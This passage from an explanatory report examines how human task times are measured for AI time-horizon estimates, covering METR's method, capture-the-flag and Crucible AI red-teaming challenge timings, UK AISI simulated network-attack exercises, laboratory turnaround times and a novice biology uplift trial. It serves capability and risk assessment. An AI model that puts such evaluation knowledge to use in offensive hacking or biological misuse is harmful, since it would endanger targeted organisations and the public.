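Contractors are slower partly because they have to learn things an insider already knows. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. People also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. All of this is labor, but a person who does the same job every week would skip most of it.

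METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. This affects which expert an assessor should ask. A specialist who has done a procedure many times might need 12 minutes for work that takes a skilled newcomer two hours. If the assessor enters 12 minutes into the curve, the predicted success of the invented agent rises from 77% to 96%, and the plan looks easier for AI than it is.

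### What kind of work it covers

A horizon of eight hours on software tasks doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. When METR compared several domains in 2025, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more for software, scientific questions and competition mathematics, but their horizons for operating a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter. In his note on limitations, Kwa gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. These values are out of date because models have improved since then, but a large gap between domains would still affect any comparison of a software horizon with a plan that involves physical work.

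The growth step's two hours of labor consist of handling yeast, but the agent's eight-hour horizon was measured on software tasks. If the agent's horizon for handling yeast were 50 times shorter, or just under ten minutes, the curve would predict a success rate of about 10%. Using a horizon from the wrong domain can therefore distort the result as much as counting the incubation time, but it makes the agent look more capable than it is rather than less.

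Even within software, the result depends on which tasks METR includes. When METR adopted a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a horizon of five hours and 20 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from two hours and 50 minutes to about 12 hours.

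These values are not quite final, since METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements in March 2026. METR issued its warning about horizons above 16 hours in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. Measuring a long horizon accurately requires many tasks of about that length that the agent sometimes fails, and METR had too few.

Longer tasks would help with this, but they also make clear rules about which time to count more important, because nobody can finish a task of several weeks in one sitting. If one team counts nights and long computations and another leaves them out, the first team's length for the same task could be several times the second's.

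### Is length a good measure of difficulty?

All of these comparisons assume that tasks which take people longer are also harder for AI agents. In 2023, before METR made its measurements, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed rating artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-like abilities, by how much time its human competitors have. As Kwa and colleagues describe it, a "one-month AGI" would outperform most knowledgeable people who had a month of working hours for the same task.

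Ngo proposes giving people a set amount of time and testing whether the AI does better. RE-Bench works similarly, with an eight-hour limit. For most other tasks, METR measures how long people take to finish and then tests whether the AI can finish too. The horizon is only meaningful if agents succeed less often on tasks that took people longer, which researchers can check.

The forum post *The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that time is a poor measure of difficulty in general. Claude Shannon took about five years to develop information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein on AXRP, observed that people who know how to solve a simple differential equation may take no longer to solve it than to multiply two two-digit numbers by hand.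 Far fewer people can solve the equation, but a measure based only on the times of those who succeed would rate the two tasks as equally difficult.

Rein replied that METR wants to leave out expertise as far as possible. AI models could already answer olympiad mathematics questions that very few people can solve, but they often failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. A test that ranks questions by how few people can answer them would miss this weakness. Rein thinks that how long a task takes people with the right expertise may come closer to measuring an agent's ability to pursue a goal over many actions, though he calls this speculative. His reply is reasonable for a general measure of AI progress, but it is less helpful to an assessor whose plan contains a short step that requires rare knowledge, because the horizon was not meant to measure that kind of difficulty.

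Kwa and colleagues also found that changing one task made it slower for people but easier for an AI model. The task involves finding a fact in a collection of documents. They gave the files meaningless names and removed the name of the relevant report from the instructions. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact name in the instructions, which didn't match the name of the file, and then guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely.

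*OSWORLD 2.0* provides broader evidence for the objection. XLANG Lab and its collaborators counted a task as easy for people if a skilled user needs less than 30 minutes to do it, and as easy for agents if five AI models averaged above 0.7 out of 1 on it. Of the tasks that were easy for people, only 11.1% were also easy for the agents, and 44.4% were hard for them, with average scores below 0.3. For example, a person can close a moving pop-up window without thinking, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots may click where the window used to be. The researchers conclude that trends in time horizons on software tasks carry over only partially to general computer use.

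Length still appears to matter in their data, however. Of the tasks that take people more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for the agents. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks under 45 minutes, but none of the models shown completed any that take people more than 163 minutes. The weak result for easy tasks may also be based on as few as nine tasks, since the three shares are multiples of one ninth. The researchers describe their cutoffs for "easy" and "hard" as illustrative. The data suggest that long tasks are usually hard for these agents, but that short ones are not reliably easy.

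METR doesn't claim that task length predicts success on every benchmark. It excludes a benchmark from its main comparison if the slope *β* is below 0.25 for more than half of the models, because human time is then too weak a predictor of success. For the video tests, it argues that a percentage score may be more informative than a time horizon. It also found that the price of a freelance programming job, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, didn't predict whether o1 could do it. METR could not explain this result, which is awkward because the jobs resemble the software tasks on which length does predict success.

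The stronger part of METR's reply concerns the trend. Kwa and colleagues compared messier and less messy tasks that take people less than an hour, and found that success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. In the comments on *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, one of the paper's authors pointed to such checks when the post's author called them very narrow. The post's author corrected one detail but maintained that the checks reveal little about when AI will gain world-transforming abilities. They can both be right, because similar rates of improvement make the growth of the horizon more credible but don't show how likely an agent is to succeed at a particular step.

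If a person can do a step in a harmful plan quickly, that is therefore weak evidence that an AI agent could do it, unless agents have already succeeded at similar work. An agent that can complete hours-long software tasks may still fail at a step that takes a person ten minutes if the step depends on watching a changing process or judging a result by eye.

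## What do the human times quoted for hacking tasks measure?

METR timed hired professionals one at a time, but many of the human times quoted for hacking come from "capture-the-flag" contests, in which participants break into a deliberately vulnerable system and submit a hidden piece of text, the flag, as proof. The organizers want to know who found the flag and when, but have little reason to record how many people worked on a problem or whether they stopped to sleep. Their times can therefore be far from the hours of labor that a time horizon is meant to reflect.

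Researchers get human times for these tasks in four main ways:

| Source | Whose time | What the clock covers | Kind of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-solve time in a contest | The fastest team, often of unknown size | Release of the problem to the first correct flag | Elapsed time, including any sleep or work on other problems |
| Solve time on an open platform | Every user who succeeds, averaged | First submission to successful submission | Calendar time |
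| Timed attempt | One expert | Start of the attempt to the solution | Close to labor, if the clock stops for breaks |
| Expert estimate | An imagined expert | Whatever the estimator had in mind | Usually meant as labor, but often not stated |

### The challenge that took 54 days

In *AIRTBench*, Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) tested 12 AI models on 70 challenges from Crucible, a platform run by the security company Dreadnode where people practice attacking AI systems. People who solved "turtle", one of the hardest challenges, took an average of 1,296.5 hours, or 54 days. Three models solved it, in 18 seconds, 9 minutes and 18 minutes. On an easier challenge, "bear4", the human average was 41.6 hours, while nine models took between 24 and 84 seconds. Dawson and colleagues conclude that models finish in minutes what typically takes people hours or days, and that models are over 5,000 times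 as efficient on hard challenges.

The definition of human time comes from an earlier paper on the same platform that Dawson and colleagues cite, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025). The clock starts at a user's first submission and stops at the successful one, and it keeps running during breaks of any length. Mulla and colleagues call this "total calendar time" and distinguish it from active time. It also leaves out a little labor, because users read the instructions and prepare their first attempt before the clock starts.

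It seems very likely that the later paper uses the same clock. If so, the 1,296.5 hours include nights, jobs, holidays and weeks in which the person had forgotten about the challenge. If they were all labor, they would amount to almost eight months of full-time work on a single puzzle. Suppose someone tries a challenge for 20 minutes on a Saturday, gives up, and solves it in ten minutes three weeks later. The labor is half an hour, but the platform records about 504 hours. In Mulla and colleagues' data, one challenge was solved by automated means by only one user, for whom the platform recorded 2,047 hours, or 85 days.

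A few absences like this can make up most of an average. In *AIRTBench*, 148 people solved bear4 in an average of 41.6 hours, or about 6,150 hours in total. One person who tried the challenge and came back to solve it eight months later would account for 95% of that total.

The medians are much lower. Mulla and colleagues report that users who solved a challenge spent a median of 22 minutes on it. Elsewhere they give medians of 1.5 minutes for manual solutions and 11.6 minutes for automated ones. It's not clear how to reconcile these figures, but all are in minutes rather than days.

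The difference is especially large for the challenge "whatistheflag4". People who solved it manually took 321 hours on average, but Mulla and colleagues also give a figure of 3.9 minutes, apparently the median. Eight of the models in *AIRTBench* solved it in 1.6 to 19.9 minutes, and five of them took longer than 3.9 minutes. So the models were either thousands of times faster than people or about equally fast, depending on which human time one uses.

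The averages also depend heavily on which users the researchers include. For whatistheflag4, Mulla and colleagues report an overall average of 288.3 hours, while Dawson and colleagues, who count fewer users, report 11.5 hours. For an easy challenge called "pieceofcake", the two averages are 12.5 hours and half an hour. For both challenges, the first average is 25 times the second.

### What the speed comparison can bear

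The comparison does support a claim about calendar time. Volunteers who start a challenge on Crucible may put it aside for weeks, whereas a model keeps working until it succeeds or runs out of steps. This difference matters to someone who wants to know how soon after the first attempt a weakness might be found. But the comparison doesn't show that a model works 5,000 times as fast as a person, because the volunteers probably weren't working for most of the hours counted.

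Even the calendar comparison covers only successes. Four of the 69 people who tried turtle solved it, and each of the three successful models did so in only one of ten runs. The quoted minutes are for the successful run. A person relying on one of these models would probably need several runs, including failed ones. Across all challenges, failed runs averaged 186 conversation turns, compared with 19 for successful runs. This matters less on bear4, where all nine models succeeded in at least 80% of their runs.

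The models' times include some waiting too, which has little to do with how fast the models work. Crucible limits how quickly users can send requests, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ran into these limits in 38% of its runs.

Mulla and colleagues already have the data for a fairer comparison. They divide each user's activity into sessions, starting a new one when more than five minutes pass between submissions. Adding up a user's sessions would leave out long absences, but also any thinking the user did away from the platform, so the true labor would usually lie between this total and the calendar time. The median session total for each challenge would be much more useful than an average of calendar times.

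### How much work did the fastest team do?

First-solve times, which competitors call "first blood" times, measure how long the fastest team took, but they don't show how the team used that time. A team usually has several problems to solve and can work on them in parallel or one after another.

Suppose a team of three submits the first correct flag ten hours after the organizers release the problem. The team's labor is at most 30 person-hours, and it may be far less:

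| What the team did | Labor | Serial labor |
|---|---|---|
| All three worked on the problem for the full ten hours | 30 hours | At most 10 hours |
| They took turns, with one person working at a time | 10 hours | At most 10 hours |
| They spent eight hours asleep or on other problems, then one person solved it | 2 hours | 2 hours |

Multiplying the elapsed time by the size of the team gives only an upper limit on labor. The result alone gives no useful lower limit. Serial labor can't exceed ten hours in any of these cases, because only ten hours elapsed.

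Since a time horizon comes closest to serial labor, an assessor who knows only the elapsed time should treat ten hours as the maximum for this team and shouldn't enter 30 hours into the curve. The invented agent with an eight-hour horizon has a predicted chance of success of 77% on a two-hour task, 45% on a ten-hour task and 24% on a 30-hour task.

These limits apply only to the winning team. A typical expert might need much longer, because the winners are the fastest of everyone who entered and may include a specialist in the right technique. So a first-solve time can be longer than the winners' labor but shorter than the labor a typical expert would need.

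### From six minutes to three hours

In 2025, Sean Peters, a software engineer, applied METR's method to hacking. He combined five collections into a set of 552 tasks, from terminal commands that take a second to contest problems that took the first team to solve them up to 25 hours. Each model attempted each task once, with a limit of 15 or 25 tool calls on the contest problems. The best models had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, a tenth of what METR had found for software. The horizon had doubled roughly every five months.

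Only 40 of the 552 tasks had human times from contest records. Peters estimated most of the others, often with help from an AI model, and says he relied heavily on that help for the longer and more complex tasks. He also used the first-solve times as reference points for estimating other contest problems. If those times were too short for a typical expert, his estimates for the problems without records would be too short as well.

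Peters had already suggested that elite teams were probably much faster than the professionals METR hired. When a commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that first-solve times describe the fastest group rather than a typical expert, Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason for his low horizons. It could explain most of the gap with METR's results, since the maintainers in METR's own comparison were 5 to 18 times as fast as outside contractors. Peters suggests the horizons may also be low because hacking often involves long exploration with little feedback, and because one wrong step can ruin an attack.

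In a follow-up plan, *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) proposed to fix several of these weaknesses. He and a colleague, Jack Payne, would run each model three to five times per task. They would add vulnerabilities from real software, because all the long tasks in the first study came from contests. They would also pay a security expert to estimate task times and check the estimates against first-solve times where they existed.

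Peters's *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* describes a study with ten professional security practitioners. Lyptus Research, a nonprofit group that grew out of Peters's work, published the results in 2026. Its call for paid participants, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, asked for "real-world time data" on tasks matched to each person's skills. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, a newsletter summary, describes the results as time estimates "calibrated by" the ten professionals. This suggests that the task lengths are partly estimates adjusted to fit real attempts, rather than direct measurements of every task.

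The study drew on 291 tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, two models from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had 50% horizons of roughly three hours under the study's standard limit on computation. A higher limit produced a much longer horizon for GPT-5.3 Codex. The horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

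Better models can't account for the whole increase from six minutes to three hours. The best models in the two studies are eight to ten months apart. At one doubling every 5.7 months, six minutes would have grown to 16 to 20 minutes, about a tenth of three hours. The newer models were above the trend, which may explain part of the remaining gap, but the human times, the tasks and the limits on the models also changed. The two studies therefore don't show how much of the difference comes from replacing first-solve times.

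The doubling times also differ. Peters reports five months and Lyptus 9.8 months, both for trends that start with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Extending Peters's trend backward from six minutes in mid-2025 implies a horizon of a few hundredths of a second for GPT-2, whereas Lyptus gives it 30 seconds. Nobody has timed a person on a task that short, so the implied horizon means little. The 5.7-month figure is more useful for judging recent progress because it depends less on how researchers rate very old models.

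### How the UK AI Security Institute assigns times

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, uses both timed attempts and estimates to work out how long a cyber expert would take on a hacking task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a collection of short, self-contained tasks, over a third of which experts have completed against the clock. For the rest, AISI uses experts' estimates, which it warns could be too high or too low.

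Timed attempts by individuals avoid the problem of team size, and the participants know they are being timed. But AISI doesn't specify whether the clock stops for breaks or long computations. This matters little for a 15-minute task but more for the longest one, whose 12 hours could mean a day and a half of work or a single day including meals and rest.

Only six tasks are rated at eight hours or longer, and AISI has few human timings for them. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, even with a fairly low limit on computation. AISI therefore can't tell how long a task would have to be before these models became unreliable.

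AISI focuses on the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, so its horizons aren't directly comparable with the 50% horizons from Lyptus. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The rates of growth are easier to compare. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI considered it too early to say whether this was a new, faster trend.

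AISI also tests models on simulated computer networks, where they must carry out a whole attack rather than solve one isolated problem. One of these exercises, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a single long task and measures progress by the share of steps a model completes. The newer of the two Mythos Preview versions AISI tested finished the exercise in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten.

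AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for this exercise, an attack on a small, undefended company network to which the attacker already has access. The estimate therefore includes moving through the network and reaching the final objective. It excludes getting in, avoiding detection by defenders, and preparing to attack a real target, such as choosing a company and learning how it operates.

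The 20 hours is most naturally read as one person's labor, or two and a half working days. Without a breakdown by step, though, we can't tell how much of that time an expert would spend waiting for programs to finish. AISI has only two such exercises, so it doesn't use this one to calculate time horizons, and any error in the 20 hours doesn't affect the doubling times above. The figure can't support a comparison with the length of real attacks, though people will naturally make one. A real attacker could need more than 20 hours from start to finish.

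### The waiting that exercises remove

Exercises are designed so that participants can keep working. The target is ready, it is small, and it usually responds at once. In a real operation, an attacker may have to wait for several things:

- Scans of a large network can take a long time, while an exercise may have only a few machines to examine.
- Some attacks depend on long computations. The designers of an exercise can choose problems that need little computing power, so that everyone can finish.
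- Other people's actions can hold up an attack, for example if it can't continue until an employee replies to a message or logs in. Most exercises have no employees.
- Attackers may work slowly on purpose, because a burst of activity is easier to notice. In an undefended exercise they gain nothing by being patient.

The first three mainly add waiting time, so leaving them out makes the exercise take much less calendar time than a real operation but barely changes the labor. In that respect, a clean exercise is a good source of task lengths for a time horizon.

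An attacker who deliberately moves slowly does more than wait. They also have to decide when it is safe to act and check whether anyone has noticed, which is labor and may be difficult. An undefended exercise removes this work along with the waiting, so its human time is too low even as a measure of labor. AISI is developing exercises with active defenses, partly to make them more realistic.

It is also less clear when to start timing if a task includes defenders. In the exercises described in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), defenders get 30 minutes to prepare before the attackers begin, so timing from the start of their preparation would add half an hour in which no attack takes place. The paper reports that an AI agent needed 4 hours and 11 minutes for one simulated company network, the better of two sessions. Like a first-solve time, the better result makes the task look shorter than it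 typically is.

### How each convention shifts a horizon

If every task in a test is listed at twice its true labor, the agent's horizon also comes out twice as long. The agent has succeeded and failed on the same tasks as before, but each one now counts as a longer task. The likely errors for the conventions above are:

| Convention | Listed length, compared with a typical expert's labor | Effect on the horizon |
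|---|---|---|
| First-solve time, team worked on the problem throughout | Probably too short | Too low |
| First-solve time with long breaks or other problems | Could be too short or too long | Uncertain |
| Average calendar time on a platform | Far too long | Far too high |
| Timed attempts with a limit, failures left out | Too short for hard tasks | Too low |
| Expert estimates | Could be too short or too long | Uncertain |

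Using platform times as task lengths would give absurd results. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved bear4 in all ten of its runs. If the task length were the human average from *AIRTBench*, GPT-4o would get credit for perfect reliability on a task of almost 42 hours.

Time limits are a less obvious source of error. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI tools help people with hacking tasks in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Participants had eight hours for the harder challenges and almost never solved them, according to a later comparison of people with AI agents, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). Someone who fails after eight hours would have needed longer, if they could have finished at all. As with METR's failed attempts, leaving these attempts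 out of the average would make hard tasks look shorter than they are.

Researchers can at least report the uncertainty in expert estimates. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts gave confidence intervals for how much AI would increase various risks, and the researchers carried those intervals through to the final result. The same procedure would work for task times, which these experts didn't estimate. "Between 10 and 40 hours of active work" is more useful than "20 hours" if the experts disagree that much.

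If all human times are half as long as they should be, every model's horizon is halved too, but the doubling time stays the same. Doubling times are therefore more robust than the horizons themselves, as long as the proportional error is similar for short and long tasks. Elapsed time is a fairly accurate measure of labor for a one-hour problem, but for a 20-hour problem it may include a night's sleep. Horizons would then seem to grow faster than they really do as agents progress from short tasks to long ones.

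Inflated task lengths in the test make the agent look more capable, but an inflated length for a step in a harmful plan makes the plan look further beyond AI's reach than it is, as with the fruit grower's frost program.

If the times for test tasks and the times for real operations are too long by the same factor, the errors cancel out. Assessors can't count on this, because the two sets of times usually come from different people who measure time differently.

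## How much of laboratory time is work and how much is waiting?

In the routine diagnostic tests described below, people work for about a tenth to a little over half of the time it takes to get a result. The share is much smaller when something has to grow. In the earlier example, setting up and growing the yeast takes 48 hours, only two of which are work. An experiment on growing yeast has to include that wait, whereas the designers of a hacking exercise can leave out most of the waiting.

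Many laboratories already record hands-on time separately from turnaround time, which is the elapsed time until the result. *Laboratory Automation in Clinical Microbiology* explains that a laboratory measures turnaround time from the arrival of a sample to the dispatch of the report, while a clinician measures it from taking the sample to receiving the report.

### What changes when a machine takes over

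Automation usually saves more labor than elapsed time. *Development and evaluation of the automated multipurpose molecular testing system PCRpack* compares manual and automated coronavirus testing in batches of 94 samples. The machine reduced average hands-on time by 58 minutes but turnaround time by only 27, because the unattended part of the process took half an hour longer. Patients would hardly notice the faster turnaround, but one operator could test 564 samples in an eight-hour shift instead of 376.

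The method that takes the least labor can be slower than the alternatives. *Performance Evaluation of the Luminex Aries C. difficile Assay* compares three instruments that test for a common gut infection. With 12 samples, the Xpert needed the most hands-on time but gave the fastest results, as long as it had enough slots to run them all at once.

| Test | Method | Hands-on time | Turnaround time | Share that is work |
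|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus, 94 samples | Manual | 1 h 23 min | 2 h 28 min | 56% |
| | Automated | 25 min | 2 h 1 min | 21% |
| Gut infection, 12 samples | Xpert | 28 min | 1 h 35 min | 30% |
| | Aries | 20 min | 2 h 18 min | 15% |
| | BD Max | 14 min | 2 h 7 min | 11% |

*Clinical Implementation of a High-Throughput Automated Comprehensive Genomic Profiling Test* (Ball, Romanovsky and colleagues, 2024) compared manual and robotic preparation of tumor samples for genetic sequencing at Heidelberg University Hospital. It reports that, for a batch of 48 DNA and 48 RNA samples, the robot cut hands-on time from 23 hours to 6 and total running time from 42.5 hours to 24. Both running times exclude an overnight step.

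The robot's saving in labor is believable, but it may not save any elapsed time. Every manual figure for the large batch is exactly three times the figure for a batch a third of the size, which suggests that Ball and colleagues calculated the large batch's figures instead of timing it. They also say that processing the large batch by hand would take three technicians. If each technician processed a third of the samples at the same time, they would finish in about 14 hours, ten hours sooner than the robot. The 42.5 hours would then be the sum of three people's elapsed times, which is neither labor nor turnaround time.

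The gap between the two measures is even wider when a test includes growth. In *Total Laboratory Automation Versus Manual Processing in Urine Culture Inoculation and Interpretation*, automation reduced the time experts spent on 25 specimens from about 11 minutes to two and a half. It reduced the time less experienced staff spent from almost 15 minutes to just over three, but the bacteria still had to grow before anyone could read the plates.

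### When each experiment depends on the last

In research, the result of one experiment often determines what to try next, so the waits add up. The cycle time is the elapsed time from starting one experiment to having a result that can guide the next. If a project needs *n* cycles in sequence and each takes time *c*, the project takes at least *n* × *c*.

Suppose the yeast researcher wants to improve the liquid the yeast grows in and expects to test twelve recipes. Each test takes two hours of handling and 46 hours of growth, so the cycle time is two days. If the researcher needs each result to choose the next recipe, the project takes 24 days, however quickly they interpret the results and come up with new recipes.

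If the recipes don't depend on one another, the researcher can test four at a time and finish in three cycles, which take six days. This assumes that setting up four cultures takes no longer than setting up one, for example because four people share the work. If one person sets them up in turn, the last culture starts six hours after the first, and the three cycles take six and three quarter days. The labor is 24 hours in both cases.

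Often the tests depend on one another only partly. Suppose the researcher knows that the yeast stops growing somewhere between 30 and 46 °C and wants to find the limit to within one degree. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time halves it, so four cultures are enough, one after another. Testing several temperatures at once takes less time but more cultures:

| Cultures per cycle | Cycles | Elapsed time | Cultures needed | Labor |
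|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 days | 4 | 8 hours |
| Up to 4 | 2 | 4 days | Up to 7 | Up to 14 hours |
| 15 | 1 | 2 days | 15 | 30 hours |

The elapsed times again assume enough people to set up each cycle's cultures at the same time. Quadrupling the capacity halves the elapsed time here, whereas it cut the time for the recipes to a quarter. It also adds work for the researcher, because some of the cultures turn out to be unnecessary.

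A machine that processes many samples can still take hours to return a single result. The cervical screening instrument in *Clinical Validation of the Onclarity Assay After Assay Migration* delivers its first 30 results after 4 hours and 15 minutes, then another 30 every 1 hour and 13 minutes. At that rate, 330 results take about 16 and a half hours, an average of about three minutes per sample. But a researcher who needed one result before preparing the next sample would wait more than four hours each time.

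### Where AI could save time

An AI system that helps with the recipes could save elapsed time in several ways without making the yeast grow any faster:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Failed cycles fall from one in four to one in twenty | 32 days | About 25 days |
| Four independent recipes per cycle instead of one | 24 days | 6 days |
| A robot works at weekends | 28 days | 24 days |
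| A robot works nights and weekends, if growth takes 54 hours instead of 46 | 42 days | 28 days |

Each failed cycle adds two days. If a quarter of them fail, the researcher needs 16 cycles on average to get twelve usable results. Better instructions, or a warning before a mistake, could prevent many of these repeats. AI could also help the researcher choose recipes worth testing together, which saves the most time in this example.

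The last two rows are about idle time between steps. A researcher who starts at 9:00 a.m. on a Monday and works only on weekdays can start new cultures on Wednesday and Friday mornings. The Friday culture is ready on Sunday but has to wait until Monday, so the twelve cycles take four weeks. A robot could start the next culture on Sunday. Working at night would save no time, because every culture is ready at 9:00 a.m.

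With eight more hours of growth, each culture is ready at 17:00, as the researcher leaves. A culture started on Monday waits until Thursday morning, and one started on Thursday waits until the following Monday. The researcher completes only two cycles a week and needs six weeks, while the robot needs four. The eight extra hours per cycle therefore delay the researcher by two weeks and the robot by four days. An AI system can recover part of this delay by choosing better starting times, even if a person does all the handling.

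None of the four changes shortens the growth time. Faster handling doesn't either, and it saves little because most of the time is spent waiting, as in the earlier example of a worker who is ten times as fast. The twelve cycles still take 23 days. To shorten the growth time, the researcher would need a faster-growing organism or a way to measure success earlier. A reliable prediction could also replace some experiments, removing both their growth time and their labor.

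### What novices achieved in 156 hours

The best evidence on whether AI helps untrained people with laboratory work is a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks, including measuring small volumes accurately and keeping cells alive. The tasks use harmless materials to model parts of a workflow for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions. Half could use the internet, and the others could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

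The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and had 39 four-hour sessions, so each participant had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, about 12% of the hours in those eight weeks. Study outside the sessions was against the rules. Only four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out a substantial effect in either direction.

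The results suggest a smaller benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the group with language models reached the step. From a statistical model of all five tasks, they estimate that language models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of plausible values includes no benefit.

The completion rates reflect skill more than duration. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and could repeat each task as often as they liked, but 144 of the 153 didn't finish the core tasks. Good advice was apparently not enough, since OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to participants, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by one of the trial's organizers (METR, 2026). Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language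 model, perhaps because handling techniques are easier to learn by watching. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from a similar view that untrained people often lack skill more than knowledge.

Lack of knowledge was an obstacle as well as lack of skill, since the language models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the core tasks. Time may have mattered too, because someone who failed within 156 hours might have succeeded within 300. Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials may need to last longer.

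The trial also can't provide an estimate of labor for the workflow. Hong and colleagues logged attendance, results, laboratory notebooks and computer use, including screen time, but they don't list active time at the bench among the data they recorded. A participant could have spent a session handling cells, reading or waiting. Hong and colleagues also measured how long participants took to complete each task, but they treat this as a rough indicator of overall efficiency because participants worked on several tasks in parallel. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which take time in a real project.

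The clearest difference in time was in cell culture, where the group with language models succeeded about six days earlier on average and with fewer attempts. That average includes people who never succeeded within the eight weeks, so it partly reflects the higher success rate with language models (68.8% compared with 55.3%) and doesn't show how much time each successful participant saved. Fewer failed attempts would explain the saving even if the cells grew no faster.

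Language models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and METR notes that companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was still running. The organizer who wrote the post proposes a new trial about every six months. No published trial appears to have tested novices in a physical laboratory with models from 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), still relies on the trial by Hong and colleagues for this question.

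Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has so far helped mainly with digital tasks. They cite another 2026 study in which, on biology tasks done at a computer, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also cite a dissenting analysis, according to which laboratory trials understate the risk because practical know-how is less of a barrier than people assume. The trial by Hong and colleagues is evidence against the strongest version of that argument, at least for novices with 2025 models. It has little bearing on trained biologists, who already have the hands-on skills and may be better at spotting bad advice.

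### How much of the delay is avoidable?

Malina, a machine learning engineer at a biotechnology company, argues in *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* (2025) that biologists tolerate far too much delay. He writes that contractors can take days to quote a price and that it often takes several emails to locate a sample. He contrasts this with a company that sequences small loops of DNA overnight for $15 each. Contractors could remove much of the delay without any new biology.

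In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty puts more weight on the speed of the biology itself. Human cells divide only about once a day, and even *E. coli*, which laboratories use partly because it grows quickly, needs about 20 minutes. He quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who hopes that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. But Amodei accepts that growing cells or waiting for reactions can take days or weeks, "with no obvious way to speed it up".

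The two positions are compatible because they mostly concern different parts of the same delay. Cloning, the routine procedure of copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, takes up to a week. McCarty estimates that using bacteria that grow twice as fast, or a method without living cells, would save a day or two. This implies that growth takes two to four days if the saving comes from doubling its speed, or one to two days if it comes from eliminating growth. The rest of the week is handling, other waits and idle time, which better organization could reduce. McCarty doesn't treat growth rates as fixed either, and mentions a marine bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes, although switching to a new organism also takes work.

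In a 2026 blog post, Carroll objects instead that laboratory work is too varied to automate all at once. During his PhD in plant biology, he once had to buy a fresh coconut, crack it open in the laboratory and filter the water for an experiment. He expects automation to proceed task by task, starting with procedures that laboratories run in huge numbers. He says that if a machine had done all his cloning, he would have spent that time at the microscope.

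The cost of setting up a machine makes this prediction plausible. Suppose it takes an engineer 40 hours to adapt a robot to a new procedure, and the robot then saves 58 minutes of labor per run, as in the coronavirus tests. The effort pays off after 42 runs, which a diagnostic laboratory with six batches a day reaches in a week. A researcher who needs twelve runs would save less than 12 hours of labor after spending 40. (The robot might still be worthwhile if it saves elapsed time by working on Sundays.)

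AI could change this calculation by reducing the setup work. In *WetRobo* (2026), an AI agent observed a laboratory and wrote its own programs for a robot arm, so the biologists didn't have to train a model or guide the arm by hand. The agent completed a task with a cap in two laboratories, while a robot-control model trained on demonstrations from the first laboratory worked there but failed in the second. That is encouraging for small laboratories, but handling a cap is a small part of an experiment.

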